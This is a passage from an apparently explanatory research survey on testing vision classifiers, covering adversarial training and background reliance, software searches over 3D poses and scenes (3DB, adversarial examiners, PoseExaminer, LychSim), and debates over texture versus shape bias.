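The fifth dataset was ObjectNet. To account for differences in ordinary accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. The same ratio for ImageNet-C, where distortions affect both object and background, stayed roughly constant. The researchers concluded that the result was due to reliance on backgrounds and similar cues rather than lower accuracy in general.

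This control isn't fully convincing. The standard classifiers in ObjectNet's original test all lost a similar number of points, whether they were strong or weak. If that holds generally, less accurate models must have lower ratios even without adversarial training. ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so sensitivity to those changes could lower the ratio too. The 18.9% figure is also less striking because the standard MobileNet that Xiao and colleagues tested had a 13.6-point gap, which is 19.5% of its accuracy on matching backgrounds.

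Comparing the two types of adversarial training gives a better answer. At each of the five strengths, the L2- and L∞-trained networks have similar ImageNet accuracy, and in nine of the ten pairs the L∞-trained network is slightly less accurate. If low accuracy caused the reliance on backgrounds, the L∞-trained networks should rely on them at least as much, but the L2-trained networks rely on them more. L2 training therefore probably increases reliance on backgrounds by more than lower accuracy would explain, though how much more is unclear. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on six other architectures, all convolutional networks designed before 2019, so their evidence doesn't directly cover the types of model widely used today.

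The later team does not cite Perturber. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied robustness to attacks and to natural changes together, and they trace their question to earlier experiments that added noise to photographs. Perturber's finding therefore doesn't appear to have prompted the work that best supports it, but the agreement between the two teams is stronger evidence because the later team wasn't trying to confirm the earlier one's claim.

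### Why resisting attacks could increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model that predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine y. Spurious features, such as a background, merely tend to go along with it. If an attacker can change the features x by at most ε, the largest error on an example is

|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q

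where θ holds the model's weights and ⟨x, θ⟩ is its prediction. The first term is the ordinary error. The second is what the attacker can add, and it depends only on the weights and on how the attack's size is measured. For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of squared weights. For an L∞ attack it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes, it is the largest single weight.

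When one core feature and one spurious feature almost always agree, the model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it between them and make nearly the same ordinary predictions. But the attacker's power may differ. The table gives the number that multiplies ε in each case. In the last column, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so it needs only a third of the weight.

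| Attack | Core feature only (1, 0) | Equal split (0.5, 0.5) | Split with a larger spurious feature (0.5, 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under an L1 or L2 limit, a model that also uses the spurious feature forces the attacker to divide a limited perturbation between features, so adversarial training leads the model to spread its weight across them. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature is larger in scale. This fits the experiments, in which L2 training had the more consistent effect. The weight on the spurious feature causes errors when the background no longer matches the object.

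Another experiment supports the idea that a spurious cue can help against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 photographs a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more often the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on images with the same tints. The tint helped up to four times as much on attacked images as on unattacked ones.

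The researchers acknowledge that the explanation has limits. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object's shape and colour. It also doesn't cover rotation, which changes the appearance of the object itself.

### When the effect reverses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked more closely at the conditions in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They also used linear models with a core and a spurious feature, but to sort examples into two classes. They varied how often the spurious feature matches the class in training and how easily each feature separates the classes.

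Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into two stages. They trained one classifier on clean data and used it to calculate an attack on every example, then trained a second classifier on the altered data. They tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature matches the class only half the time.

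Training on L2 attacks generally lowered accuracy on this balanced test. Training on L∞ attacks lowered accuracy when the spurious feature almost always matched the class in training and was easier to use than the core feature. But it often raised accuracy when the match was only moderate, and could do so even when the match was very strong if the core feature was easier to use. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave the same pattern.

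These results come from artificial data with two numbers per example, and Wang and colleagues note that in real images it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to use. Still, the results are a reason not to extend Perturber's finding to every adversarially trained model. The ResNet-50 in the Background Challenge test had L2 training, the type for which theory and experiment most consistently predict harm. Wang and colleagues credit Moayeri and colleagues with the first study of this interaction and don't cite Perturber either.

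### What exploration added to an existing benchmark

The Background Challenge and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had both been public for more than a year when the Perturber paper appeared, so anyone could have tested the model on the benchmark. But people had little reason to suspect that a defence against faint pixel patterns would make a network more dependent on backgrounds such as grass or sky. Two participants saw signs of this while experimenting with a race car scene in Perturber, which gave the team a specific question to test with the benchmark.

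The benchmark provided thousands of photographs, correct labels and a score that others can check, which the sessions could not. If an existing benchmark can measure a failure, routinely running every available model on that benchmark may cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

Rotation is a better example in favor of exploration because the participants' observation led to a new test, but that test used too few objects to be conclusive.

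## What does software find when it searches the scene's settings instead of a person?

Search programs can test a classifier on millions of scenes, far more than a person could look at, and they have found failures in almost every model they examined. In the best-known experiment, Inception-v3 mislabelled about 97% of random poses of familiar objects. But such figures depend heavily on which scenes the researchers let the program choose from. Some of the most useful results are much narrower, such as one background that makes a classifier fail at one level of zoom.

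### Three ways to search for a misleading pose

Alcorn and colleagues wanted to know whether software could find a pose that makes Inception-v3 see a particular wrong thing, such as an accordion where there is a bus. The six pose numbers are sideways position, vertical position, depth, yaw, pitch and roll. Yaw turns the object like a car changing direction, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tilts it to one side. The program looks for the pose

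w* = the w that maximises f_t(R(w; φ))

where f_t is the probability of the chosen wrong class t. The other scene parameters, φ, stay fixed.

The team compared three search methods. Random search tries ten random poses at each of 30 depths, then keeps sampling around the two most promising depths. The finite-difference method starts from a good random pose and improves it step by step. To find out which way to move, it nudges each number w_i slightly up and down, renders both versions and estimates the slope of the loss L, which is low when the target class has a high probability:

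slope_i = [L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

The third method also follows the slope, but it uses a differentiable renderer, which lets a program calculate the slope directly from the classifier's output back to the pose.

For each of 30 objects, the targets were the 50 wrong classes that random sampling had produced most often. Each method had 50 attempts per target and 100 steps per attempt.

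| Method | Attempts that reached the target class (median, %) | Probability of the target class (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92 | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32 | 0.22 |

Finite differences did best but used far more computation. The program stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it adjusts nine numbers instead of six and needs 18 renders to estimate the slopes once. A hundred steps take about 1,800 renders, whereas random search probably needs only one render per step. The gap might have been smaller if both methods had used the same number of renders.

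The differentiable renderer gave noisy slopes. It also rendered lighting and object surfaces slightly differently from the ordinary renderer, so its 32% isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures. Random search did surprisingly well, probably because six numbers are few enough to sample densely and wrong answers are so common.

### How often random poses fail

To see how common they are, Alcorn and colleagues rendered three million random poses of each object on a plain grey background, a million at each of three light levels. The objects were 20 vehicles and 10 other things that might appear near a road. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the images correctly.

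Recognition rates varied a lot between objects. Inception-v3 recognised the jeep in 0.29% of poses, the school bus in 3.48% and the umbrella in 49.88%. In a separate test on balls, which look much the same from every side, it was wrong on only 4–5% of the images of three soccer balls. It was wrong on nearly half of the images of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though its wrong answers were often reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

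Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Most of the errors had low confidence. The typical probability of the top class was 0.21 when the model was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. A system that ignored uncertain answers would therefore avoid many of these errors, but not all, because the model still gave the objects 797 different wrong labels with a probability of at least 0.7.

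Accuracy was low at every light level. For the typical object, it differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between levels, so the team also concluded that lighting would not change the main result. That difference is large compared with the typical accuracy of 3.09%, however, so lighting may matter a good deal for the few poses that the model can recognise.

### Why the 97% figure depends on the choice of poses

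The 97% error rate is an average over poses that the team sampled evenly from every possible angle and a wide range of distances, and few photographs show objects in poses like these.

Depth varied over a range of 28 units. When Alcorn and colleagues checked the quality of their renders, they placed the camera 4, 6 and 8 units from the object, which they considered common views in ImageNet. At least 70% of the random poses must have been farther away than any of these. At 24 units, an object looks a third as wide as it does at 8 and covers a ninth of the area. Most of the correct answers in the random test came from poses close to the camera.

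The angles were just as unusual. If a program draws pitch and roll evenly from the full circle, the object is within 15 degrees of upright in both directions in only about one pose in 72. The object's centre could also be anywhere in the frame, so the edge of the picture may have cut off part of the object.

In the quality check, the team kept each object upright and turned it in 30-degree steps at the three closer distances. Inception-v3 was right on 83.2% of these images, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet. The background and lighting were slightly different, but the model and the 3D objects were the same. A test with half its poses from each set would give an accuracy of about 43%.

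The 97% figure shows that the classifier recognises these objects in only a small part of the full range of poses. This is a limitation, because a bus can overturn, but the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail on a road. Many distant or extreme views may also contain too little information for even a person to name the object, and Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

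### Small movements that change the answer

A second experiment depends less on distant poses. The team took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table shows the result for the typical object and starting pose.

| What changed | Wrong answers (%) | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
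| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.17° |

A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was therefore enough to cause an error. A finer search might have found smaller turns, since 100 random values around a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average. But the starting poses were the rare successes from the random test, and many of them may already have been close to failing. Upright objects at an ordinary distance were much more stable, and Inception-v3 recognised most of them at most angles around the full circle.

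### Do the failures carry over to other models?

Alcorn and colleagues next collected poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 0.9 confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet, from 2012, misclassified 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

These figures provide little evidence that the models share a weakness, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of ordinary random poses of the same objects wrong. Selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 barely changed AlexNet's error rate. The wrong labels are better evidence. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%, far more than we would expect by chance with so many possible labels.

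YOLOv3 is an object detector, which marks where objects are as well as naming them, and it was trained on a different set of photographs from Inception-v3. The test used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognises well in common poses, with the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly as a baseline. YOLOv3 was right on 81.0% of those poses and on 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong, so the two models tend to fail on the same poses.

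### Retraining on the failures

To see whether training on unusual poses would reduce these failures, the team added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to ImageNet and trained a new AlexNet on the combined set. They tested it on random poses of those objects and of seven new objects from the same classes.

| Objects | Errors before (%) | Errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.67 | 6.7 |
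| Seven new objects | 99.81 | 89.2 |

The network had learned to recognise 30 particular 3D models in any pose, but not their classes. With only one 3D model per class, it had little chance to learn what different school buses, for example, have in common. It may also have used the grey background as a clue, since the ImageNet photographs didn't have it. This remedy failed, but training on many more objects might still work. The team couldn't test that because no large public collection of high-quality 3D models existed at the time.

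### How 3DB organises a search

Alcorn and colleagues studied one kind of change with code written for the purpose. 3DB makes it possible to run many such studies with the same software. Leclerc and colleagues describe a workflow with five steps:

1. The user collects 3D models of objects and environments to place them in.
2. The user chooses the controls, which are the settings that may vary, such as orientation, zoom or background.
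3. A search policy picks combinations of those settings, and 3DB renders them.
4. The user loads the vision model to be tested.
5. The user examines the results in a dashboard.

3DB comes with more than ten types of control, and users can write their own. Some controls change the 3D scene and others change the rendered image. A text file sets the range of each control, for example from −3.14 to 3.14 radians for a full rotation.

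3DB's documentation page *Writing a configuration file* describes two search policies. Random search renders a chosen number of randomly drawn scenes, while grid search renders every combination of evenly spaced values. With five values per setting, a grid search over the three rotation angles needs 125 renders, and adding the three position settings raises this to 15,625. Neither policy uses the model's earlier outputs to decide what to render next, although users can add a policy that does.

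The dashboard lists settings that caused failures, results for each object and averages over all objects. Its heat map shows accuracy for every combination of two settings, and the user can fix the remaining settings with sliders or average over them. 3DB can also colour an object's surface to show how accurate the model is when each part is visible. Leclerc and colleagues used this colouring to notice that accuracy on a coffee mug fell when its inside was in view.

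In 3DB's main experiments, one realistic image took about 15 seconds to render, but the system spread the work over many processors and produced around 100 images per second. It must have been rendering about 1,500 images at once. Perturber's simpler graphics can keep up with a single user on a laptop, but a search like this needs a large computing cluster.

### Backgrounds and the orange that failed in one place

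Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 classes. They first placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, angles and sizes. The model's accuracy on the orange and the lemon depended on the background much more than its accuracy on the tennis ball did. Average accuracy on a grey pier was one-fifth of that in a factory yard.

They then rendered the coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best when the mug was in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst when it was in front of buildings, cities and interiors. If the classifier had relied on typical surroundings, it should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs.

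The team suggests that clutter explains this. They measured the complexity of each background by how many edges it contained, and found that the model misclassified the mug more often in front of complex ones. Sometimes it predicted objects that weren't there, such as "birdhouse", its second most common prediction for a mug beside a pond. Typical surroundings may still have an effect, because indoor scenes also tend to be more cluttered and the study didn't separate the two.

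The mug was a weak choice for this test. Even in simple poses on a white background, the classifier recognised the 3D mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. Many of the errors may therefore have been unrelated to the background. The comparison between backgrounds is still useful, because the same mug appeared in all of them.

The orange that the classifier got wrong at double zoom against one mountain background is the best example of what a combined search can find. If the model failed completely in one of 20 equally common environments, its average accuracy at that zoom would fall by only five percentage points, which a tester could easily miss. A tester who tried the environments only at another zoom level would miss the failure entirely. A grid that varies both settings shows the failure because it records the result for each combination separately.

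Leclerc and colleagues also used 3DB to swap the objects' textures, and recreated some of the rendered scenes in a real room to check the results.

### Examiners that learn from the model's answers

A random or grid search keeps testing easy scenes even when the model can clearly handle them. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a search that uses each of the model's answers to choose the next scene. The paper compares a fixed test set to a standardised exam and its own method to an interview, in which the examiner can follow up on a weak answer.

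An adversarial examiner also changes what the test measures. An ordinary test averages the model's loss, a measure of error, over typical scenes. The examiner looks for the worst scene for each object and then averages over objects:

score = average over objects i of [ max over s of loss(f(R(i, s)), y_i) ]

Here s holds the scene settings and y_i is the correct label. The formula only makes sense if every permitted s leaves the object recognisable to a person.

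Shu and colleagues built two examiners. One uses reinforcement learning. It starts by choosing settings at random, receives a larger reward when the vision model does worse, and gradually becomes more likely to choose settings that earned high rewards. The other uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the scene with the highest sum of predicted loss and uncertainty in that prediction.

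The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on renders of ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in 55 classes, and then tested both networks. For each class, they chose the object that the network recognised with most confidence. The examiners controlled nine settings for lighting and viewpoint. The table shows the average probability each network gave the correct class.

| Network | Examiner | Start (%) | 100 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) | 500 steps (%) |
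|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98 | 65.91 | 18.92 | 2.27 |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05 | 43.58 | 29.98 | 25.43 |
| ResNet-34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03 | 68.58 | 38.86 | 13.13 |
| ResNet-34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19 | 54.89 | 48.07 | 45.55 |

Bayesian optimisation found weaknesses sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found worse ones. Each reinforcement-learning step probably took more renders, though, because that examiner worked in batches of 32. This would mean 16,000 renders in 500 steps, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimisation.

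Some of the worst scenes may not be fair tests. Results were especially poor for barrels and bowls because both look like plain round shapes from below. A person might not be able to tell them apart from that angle either, and if so, the error isn't a robustness failure.

### A weakness planted on purpose

Testers usually don't know which weaknesses a model has, so they can't tell what a search has missed. Shu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a weakness themselves. They trained a ResNet-34 only on views from within 30 degrees of eye level, then ran the reinforcement-learning examiner on a can. As expected, the failures formed two large clusters, one from above and one from below.

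This is a good way to check a search method, but the planted weakness was very easy to find. The search could place the camera anywhere from 90 degrees below the object to 90 degrees above it, and the network had been trained on only a third of that range, so a randomly chosen angle would have exposed the weakness two times out of three. A harder check would use a weakness that covers 1% of the range, or one that appears only when two settings combine.

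### From single failures to whole regions

A single bad scene gives little guidance on how to fix a model. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) searched for rendered faces that fool face recognition models and found weaknesses that the usual validation sets don't measure. They suspected that such faces usually lie in connected regions of the simulator's settings and developed a way to find those regions.

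*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) extends this approach to models that estimate a person's 3D pose and body shape from a picture. Several reinforcement-learning agents search at once. Each is rewarded for causing large errors and for keeping away from the other agents, so that they don't all find the same failure.

After an agent finds a failure, a second program measures how far it extends. The program describes the pose with 63 numbers, three for each of 21 joints, and builds a box of permitted values around the failure. It widens the box one joint at a time, and accepts each extension only if every pose sampled from it still causes a large error and is physically possible. Liu and colleagues then test 200 more poses from inside each box to check that the model fails throughout.

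The result counts as a systematic failure because it covers a range of scenes that someone else can describe and test. The team found that four leading models got large regions of realistic poses wrong and did worse on very thin and very heavy bodies. Existing benchmarks had missed these problems.

Further training on the failures improved the models' results on two benchmarks of real people. AlexNet, by contrast, did poorly on new objects after retraining. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Liu and colleagues varied bodies, clothing and backgrounds, whereas the AlexNet experiment used only one 3D model per class.

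### Failures among ordinary training scenes

Alcorn's results may arise because ImageNet contains too few unusual poses, or because the models are fragile even in poses that are common in their training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, distinguished between these explanations by making their own training set.

They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 classes, with camera and lighting settings spread evenly over fixed ranges. The images had no texture, and the background never changed. No viewpoint was under-represented in these images, so if a network trained on them made errors within the same ranges, those errors had to have another cause.

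The team's program, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image. It tries a batch of slightly different camera or lighting settings, keeps those that weaken the classification most, and centres the next batch on them. All the settings it tries stay within the ranges used for training.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Correct images with a camera failure nearby (%) | Mean camera change (% of range) | Correct images with a lighting failure nearby (%) |
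|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased CNN | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 |
| Shift-invariant CNN | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 |
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 |

A balanced training set was therefore not enough to prevent failures. For ResNet-18, a camera change averaging less than 2% of the permitted range caused an error in 71% of cases. Even networks designed to tolerate small shifts in the image were vulnerable.

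But none of these networks was very accurate to begin with. ResNet-18 got a quarter of ordinary test images wrong, so five random scenes would include at least one error about three times out of four. The surprising result is how close the errors were to correctly classified images. The table suggests that the transformer did worst partly because it was the least accurate network, and it may not have had enough training data.

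Madan and colleagues then looked at where ResNet-18 and the other networks went wrong. The errors were scattered throughout the range of camera positions, tilts and fields of view, with no clear pattern. People, by contrast, have particular trouble with unusual viewpoints and upside-down objects.

A search program can find an error near most images without revealing any systematic pattern in when the model fails. It is useful to know that ResNet-18 often fails after a tiny camera movement, but an engineer who wants to know which scenes to avoid needs results like the boxes Liu and colleagues found.

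### LychSim's examiner

LychSim, which Ma and colleagues presented in May 2026, brings adversarial examiners to the game engine Unreal Engine 5. It combines environments made by professional artists with rules for adding and moving objects, and can produce crowded scenes, heavy occlusion and rare camera angles on demand. Researchers control it with short Python commands.

The simulator also supplies exact answers to compare with the model's. For every picture, it can produce each object's outline, distance and 3D pose, and how much of the object is hidden behind something else. A search can therefore score a model on tasks for which photographs would need hours of human labelling.

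Ma and colleagues demonstrate the examiner on one model, Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023 and which outlines objects in images. They measure its output by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the predicted and true outlines / total area covered by either

IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The examiner moves the camera over a sphere around the target object, drawing each viewpoint from a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped spread around a central viewpoint. It gets a higher reward when the IoU is lower, and after each result it shifts the distribution towards viewpoints where the model did badly.

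The published result is a set of example failures, some of them on common objects in simple surroundings. The examples show that the program can find viewpoints from which Segment Anything fails. Ma and colleagues give no failure rate and no comparison with random viewpoints, so it is unclear how common these viewpoints are or whether the learning helped. A Gaussian distribution also has only one peak, so a single run will tend to settle on one weakness and miss others. PoseExaminer uses multiple agents to address this problem.

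The LychSim project page describes the examiner as exploring both scene configurations and viewpoints. In the published experiment, the examiner moves only the camera, although the simulator would allow it to change much more.

### Language-model agents that operate the simulator

LychSim's language-model agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call functions in other software. An agent can move the camera and the objects, list what is in the scene, and add to it.

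In an example from LychSim's documentation, an agent is asked to move a table next to the window. It lists the objects, looks up the positions of the window and the table, and moves the table to new coordinates. The simulator returns "ok", which only confirms that the table has moved. The new position is about 22 centimetres from the window's, so an ordinary table might well end up partly inside the wall, and the agent would have to look at a picture to check.

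Ma and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4. They gave each model a list of furniture, the dimensions of an empty room and requirements such as a desk area and a reading corner. They also instructed each model to check its work from several angles and not to trust its first guess about which way a chair faces. The models produced complete rooms, detected some mistakes, such as a vase floating in mid-air, and made further changes on request.

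The language models also left objects colliding or in physically impossible positions. The researchers blame the models' limited spatial reasoning, but don't report how often these errors occurred or which of the two models made more. Newer models may make fewer errors.

In these demonstrations, the agents arranged rooms but did not look for weaknesses in a vision model. An ordinary Python program tested Segment Anything. An agent could be useful for testing because a tester could ask it for "places where someone might leave a mug" without specifying numerical ranges. But the agent checks its scenes by looking at pictures, so it may miss the same things as the vision model it is meant to test.

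### How a search compares with a person

Software searches much faster than a person. Alcorn and colleagues classified 90 million random renders, which would take a person almost three years of nonstop work at one second each. But a person still has to decide what the failures have in common and whether the objects are recognisable. Perturber's users make those judgements as they go, while a search program may render thousands of images that nobody could classify.

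A search is also easier to repeat, since another team can run the same program with the same settings. A grid gives the same scenes every time. A search that involves chance may not find the same failures, though the evidence is mixed. When Shu and colleagues changed the order in which their examiner chose its settings, it found the same weaknesses in a lamp. Madan and colleagues repeatedly ran CMA-Search on one network trained on simple artificial data, and it found failures near 14% of the starting points on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Retraining that network from different random weights raised the figure to 99%, so even the results of a repeatable search may not apply to another copy of the same model.

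Software has the greatest advantage over a person when a failure depends on a combination of settings. A person moving two sliders could have found the orange's failure against the mountains, but only by trying that background at that zoom. A grid covers every combination when there are only a few settings. With more settings, rendering every combination soon becomes impractical, and an adaptive search has to skip most of them. It may find a combination that makes the model fail without showing which settings mattered, so the tester still needs to change them back one at a time.

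A program can only search the settings that someone has given it. Alcorn and colleagues varied pose and used three light levels, so their search could not have found the orange's problem with one background. Liu and colleagues put less effort into varying backgrounds and clothing because early tests suggested that these mattered little. Searching the original 3DB controls would not have shown that a mug's contents affect the label a model gives it, because Leclerc and colleagues first had to think of adding a control for liquid.

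## What do changes of texture and shape show about what a model relies on?

Perturber and 3DB both reproduced the well-known finding that classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to identify objects by texture, while people identify them by shape. Later experiments have cast doubt on what that finding means. A standard network kept about 80% of its accuracy when researchers smoothed away texture and left most of the image unchanged, but only 28% when they scrambled small-scale shapes. The 3D tests avoid some of the original experiment's problems but share others, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence for the finding than it first appears.

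### The original experiment

An ordinary photograph can't show whether a classifier uses texture or shape, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two by making cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. When they repainted a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

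The team combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. The four networks in the test had classified every one of these source pictures correctly. Ten people saw each of the 1,280 resulting images for a fifth of a second and clicked on an icon to choose a category. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

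shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet (the network in Perturber) | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But these pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers used cue conflicts to try to keep the images closer to natural photographs.

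Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

### Perturber's dog and cat

Sietzen and colleagues asked whether someone could have discovered this effect with Perturber. When they morphed a dog's shape into a cat's but kept the dog's texture, the standard model did not switch to predicting a cat breed. It did switch when they morphed the texture and left the shape unchanged.

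They then repeated a patch-shuffling experiment by Zhang and Zhu (2019), cutting the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and shuffling the squares. The standard model still predicted a dog breed. A neuron that responds strongly to dog faces looking left was still active on squares that contained parts of the face or the textured body. Sietzen and colleagues concluded that the arrangement of the parts has very little influence on the prediction.

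The model trained on stylised images was more sensitive to shuffling, but it still predicted a dog breed when the dog had no texture. As a silhouette of the dog slowly turned, the standard model's predictions were unstable, especially when the dog faced the camera. The model trained on stylised images consistently predicted "white wolf", which is incorrect, although an outline may not be enough to tell a wolf from a dog.

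These results come from one dog, and some of the tests were easy to pass. In the shuffling test, any of 90 breeds counted as a success. At the network's usual input size, each square of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, which may be enough to show an eye or a nose. The morphing test may also have been uneven, because dogs and cats have similar bodies, so changing one into the other alters the shape less than changing a dog into a teapot would.

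"Texture" is also a broader term in computer graphics than in perception research. In graphics, it covers everything painted on an object's surface. For an animal, this usually includes the eyes, nose and mouth as well as the fur, so a dog given a cat's texture may also have the cat's facial features.

### Animal skins on household objects

Leclerc and colleagues added a control to 3DB that replaces an object's texture, and used it to cover mugs, bananas, hammers and other objects in the skins of seven animals, including elephant, leopard and zebra. They report eight objects and 56 combinations, though their list names ten objects. They rendered the combinations in various poses and ran a ResNet-18 on the images.

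Among images that the model had classified correctly with the original texture, the new skins cut accuracy by 90–95%, with little difference between skins. To check whether the model was following the texture, the team also looked at its wrong labels, which usually fitted the skin better than the object. The pitcher was an exception, since the model most often labelled it a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

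These images are more realistic than those made by style transfer because the skin follows the curves of the object and leaves the outline and background intact. But the comparison used only images that were classified correctly before the change, so accuracy began at 100% and could only fall. Any large change to the surface might have caused some of that fall. To find out how much, a tester could give the mug the pattern of a different ordinary mug and measure how far accuracy falls.

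### What a changed answer shows

A model that classifies a leopard-skin mug as a leopard is clearly sensitive to the mug's surface texture. It may normally recognise mugs by their surface, or it may recognise them mainly by shape but give even more weight to leopard spots as evidence of a leopard. It may also respond unpredictably because no mug in its training photographs had fur.

Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class. A mug's shape adds six points to "mug" and its glaze adds one. Leopard skin adds eight points to "leopard". If leopard skin replaces the glaze, the classifier will answer "leopard", even though shape provides six-sevenths of its evidence for mugs. If a tester instead replaced the glaze with a texture that doesn't suggest any class, "mug" would keep its six points and probably still win.

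Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a cue conflict shows which of two competing cues a model follows, but not how much the model needs either one. To measure that need, they argue, researchers should weaken one cue alone and measure the loss of accuracy.

### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of Geirhos's 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

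- a 3 × 3 shuffle, to disrupt the overall shape
- a 6 × 6 shuffle, to disrupt local shapes such as parts of the object
- a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, to reduce texture
- a greyscale copy, to remove colour

Twenty people and a range of networks classified the images. Each person saw only one version of each photograph and chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

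| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They also conclude that better training can greatly reduce the dependence on local shape. In further tests they suppressed two features at once, and the networks did best when shape was left intact.

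However, the comparison between texture and shape is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of its shape. The standard ResNet-50 may have done better with smoothing partly because half of the texture was still there. The team also acknowledges that shuffling creates new edges between the squares, which could themselves cause errors.

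Comparing people with networks avoids the first problem, because both saw the same images. After smoothing, the standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%. So this network seemed to depend on texture more than people do, although it depended on local shape more than on texture.

The two teams also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture", but a network could recognise that picture from the necks of the bottles, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Still, both sets of results indicate that the standard ResNet-50 depends more on small details than on how the whole object fits together.

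Perturber's model still recognized the shuffled dog on a 7 × 7 grid, but the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy on a 6 × 6 grid, which has larger squares. The networks and scoring rules differ, but the dog was probably an unusually easy case.

What a model relies on also depends on its task. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied much more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

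### How a 3D test can inherit a flaw

Burgert and colleagues list three problems with the original experiment. The texture cues also carry colour and fragments of shape. Style transfer spreads the texture across the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's class more of the image. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

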